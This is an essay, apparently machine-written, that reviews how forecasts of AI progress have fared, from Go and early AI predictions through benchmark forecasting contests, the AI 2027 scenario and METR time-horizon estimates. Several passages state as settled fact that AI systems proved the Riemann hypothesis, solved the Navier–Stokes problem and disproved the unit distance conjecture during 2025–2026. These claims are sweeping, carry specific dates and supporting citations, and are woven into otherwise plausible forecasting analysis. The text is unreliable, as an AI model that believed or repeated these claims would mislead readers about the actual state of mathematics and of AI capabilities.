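In 2014 the program Crazy Stone beat a leading professional at the board game Go, with a head start of four stones. *Wired* magazine asked its programmer, Rémi Coulom, when a computer would win without a head start. Coulom guessed "maybe ten years" but said he didn't like making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, studied those games and expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1 in March 2016.

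Coulom's guess was reasonable for programs like Crazy Stone, which had been getting stronger gradually. AlphaGo added deep neural networks, and Coulom's experience with the older method gave him little basis for predicting how well they would work. Lee correctly judged how strong AlphaGo was in October but didn't allow for five more months of training.

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. He cited Hinton's remark about radiologists as an example of hype and pointed to persistent faults in language models, such as making up facts. He argued that larger networks alone would not fix these faults and recommended combining networks with rule-based symbolic methods. The essay set no deadline. Within about a year OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and scores on many tests had risen sharply.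 If the title was a forecast that progress would soon stop, it was wrong. The essay's narrower points held up better. Language models went on making up facts for years, and some of the best results in mathematics now come from networks that use a symbolic program, Lean, to check their proofs.

The October 2025 posts about ten "unsolved" Erdős problems led to a similar judgement. On 22 October, the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) called the episode the latest sign that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Olson was right that the posts were misleading. But GPT-5.2 Pro helped solve a previously unsolved Erdős problem less than eleven weeks later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture after seven months, and a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis after thirteen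 months.

The column set no deadline either, and proving theorems is not the same as super-intelligence, so these results don't strictly refute it. Still, a reader who concluded that AI's progress in mathematics was slowing would have been badly wrong. The posts were good evidence that people at OpenAI had described a literature search carelessly, but very weak evidence of what the next model could do.

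### Reviews of old forecasts

Anecdotes like these can support almost any view of AI forecasts, so systematic collections are more useful. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years away, whenever the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

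AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the second finding came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. Armstrong and Sotala's data had no column for whether a person was an expert, and they had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, in which "expert authority" was one of eight options. This put 62 predictions in the expert group and 33 in the other, and five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared in both.

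Armstrong then compared the predictions by the type of person who had made them:

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who had chosen to work on general AI were the most optimistic, and other AI researchers were much more cautious, although the number of people in each group was small.

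Muehlhauser doubted that such a collection could support strong conclusions. This one contained 65 separate forecasts, and 46 of them came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection had ties to those futurists, so they may have included the forecasts that were easiest for them to find.

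A survey avoids some of these problems because it also reaches people who would never have published a prediction. In 1972, near the end of the early enthusiasm, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, only 27% expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. No machine clearly met that description by 2022, so the largest group was right. Someone who knew only the famous quotations from the time would have guessed that nearly everyone was in the first group.

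### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of a benchmark score are much easier to grade than predictions of "human-level AI", because people disagree about what would count as human-level. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. The best model then scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was 12.7%, and they expected 52% by 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high.

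Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022 by taking the most common of many answers to each problem. With a single answer per problem it scored 33.6%, still far above the forecast. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the forecast was 57.1% and the outcome was 67.5%. However, image models' resistance to deliberately altered pictures improved less than the forecasters expected. Two of the four results fell outside ranges that should have contained the outcome 90% of the time.

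The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test. In 2022 it asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related developments. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025. On AI, the participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

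| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results favour the specialists. On the Olympiad question, the likelihood ratio is 8.6 / 2.3 = 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65, but that greatly overstates the evidence, because language models improved at everything at once and the four surprises therefore count as little more than one. But over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

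Although the participants underestimated some changes, they were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the specialists 600,000.

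Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did no better than the trend formula. The institute cautions that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which such formulas work well.

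### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress over the following year. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the outcomes:

| Measure | End of 2024 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
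|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
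| Americans who call computers and technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts of benchmark scores were far better than those of 2021. The forecasters did worst on events outside the benchmarks, where they expected too little revenue and too much public concern. The starting figure for revenue was out of date and should have been about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

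*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI taking over AI research in the course of 2027 and describes the preceding years in enough detail for others to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so developments expected to take a year were taking about 18 months. For example, the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

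The same group had lengthened its forecasts during 2025, but by November 2026 it had shortened them again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, and calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. That forecast depends heavily on METR's one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

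### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence listed ten tasks, giving AI a roughly 80% chance of doing each of the first five by December and a 20% chance for each of the other five. The blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked the predictions in mid-August. Of the easier tasks, AI had finished a Pokémon game without special help and solved the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably made a simple story game. Of the harder ones, it had arguably produced mathematics good enough for a leading journal, though perhaps not a well-written paper. It had not organised a wedding for 100 guests, and nobody had clearly documented it organising a child's birthday party.

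The blog's author concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. The number of completed tasks alone doesn't show this. Three or four of the ten were done by August, which is roughly on schedule if the probabilities were right, since they imply about five by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2).

Experts were slower to adjust in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked what time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year on a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires success 80% of the time rather than 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result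 of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

A quantity that doubles every d months grows from h₀ to

h = h₀ × 2^(m/d)

after m months. About 8.4 months remained in the year, so a doubling time of seven months, which METR had measured up to early 2025, gives 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours. That matches the experts' forecast almost exactly. With the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026 for its usual measure, the answer is 7.6 hours. The experts may have reached their figure in some other way, but it is the answer that an outdated trend would have given them.

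Forecasts about mathematics were much further off. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the chance is constant (1 − 0.4^(1/15)). On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date for the next of these problems to be solved was September 2031, with a one-in-four chance of a solution before October 2028. The median date for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, 33 years ahead of the median date. The Riemann date was a weak consensus because only 21 people had contributed to it, but even the bolder forecasts would have looked far too late.

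*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed forecasts made over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Heads of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. It would have been reasonable to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Todd had also published forecasts in 2025 and found them too slow, which makes it less likely that the review was an attempt to make Todd look good.

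### Three explanations of the errors

Extrapolating from one demonstration explains the forecasts of 1957 and 1958 well, but it would also have led to good predictions after AlexNet, or after GPT-5.2 Pro solved its first Erdős problem in January 2026. A demonstration is most useful for predicting progress if the same method keeps working on harder problems as researchers give it more computing power. By the mid-1970s the methods of early AI had proved unable to do this, but neural networks have done it many times since 2012.

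Hinton's advice about radiologists came from confusing a test score with use in the world. The same confusion fits the tasks of January 2026, when AI did better than expected at Olympiad problems but apparently couldn't plan a wedding, where a mistake with one supplier can spoil the day. The error can go either way, though people who know about it tend to assume that use always lags behind scores. In 2025, AI companies' revenue exceeded expectations by more than most benchmark scores did.

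The reaction to the perceptron's mathematics, Lee Sedol's confidence and the commentary of October 2025 all came from mistaking a failure for a lasting limit. People often make this error by applying a true statement about today's systems to all later ones. Before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* correctly reported that the problem was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier, but that didn't show how long a solution would take. In 2025 de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, which was probably true then. A year later AI systems held five of the top ten places in a forecasting tournament, and de Neufville (2026) responded better than most by withdrawing the judgement in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

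None of these explanations covers the 2021 forecasts for MATH or the early 2026 forecasts for the time horizon. Those forecasters underestimated how fast a measured quantity was growing; they weren't misled by a single success or failure. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded from the case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that explicit models do better than expert judgement, and the Forecasting Research Institute's results for simple trends support this conclusion.

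Extending a trend also has weaknesses as a way to predict. It fails when a new method arrives, as one did in Go, and it predicts too little when progress speeds up, as it did on METR's time horizon. Some questions have no trend to extend, such as how close mathematicians are to proving a conjecture. A trend in a benchmark score must also flatten near 100%, which may be why the forecasters of 2025 overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. A sensible forecaster would start from the trend, check whether the most recent year differs from earlier ones, and give a range that covers both rates.

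### How famous quotations distort the record

People remember forecasts that failed in an entertaining way. Suppose 100 researchers predict the date of some advance, and 30 are too optimistic, 40 are about right and 30 are too pessimistic. If later writers quote half of the forecasts that were too optimistic and a tenth of the others, 15 of the 22 quoted forecasts, or 68%, will be too optimistic. Their readers will think most researchers were too optimistic, although only 30% were.

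The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that records what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true, and Hinton's remark was among the failures. That 20% success rate is a fair record of loud predictions, but it would be a mistake to apply it to forecasts in general, because the median forecasts of the 2025 survey were close on several benchmarks and too low on others.

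Some of the quotations are also unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. According to Muehlhauser, the article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely manage straight corridors. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but the same passage predicted that people would keep many jobs in which machines had less of an advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. When a professor asked in 1998 for the source of the chess prediction, Simon supplied it and suggested reading the whole article (Simon 1998).

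Selection favors optimistic predictions even before anyone is quoted. AI Impacts points out that optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published.

The choice of examples can also be biased against sceptics. Confident statements about what AI would never do have been easy to find since 2023, and writers who want to show that sceptics are always wrong can choose among them just as freely. For example, Coulom's guess about Go is famous because AlphaGo came so soon afterwards.

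Deadlines create a further bias. If somebody predicts that AI will not solve a problem before 2060, an early solution would prove the forecast wrong, but nobody can confirm the forecast until 2060. The forecasts settled so far therefore cover problems that were solved early and leave out those that remain unsolved. Metaculus users expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in 2059 and were wrong by decades. They expected an answer to P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, in 2072. That problem is still open, so they could yet be right.
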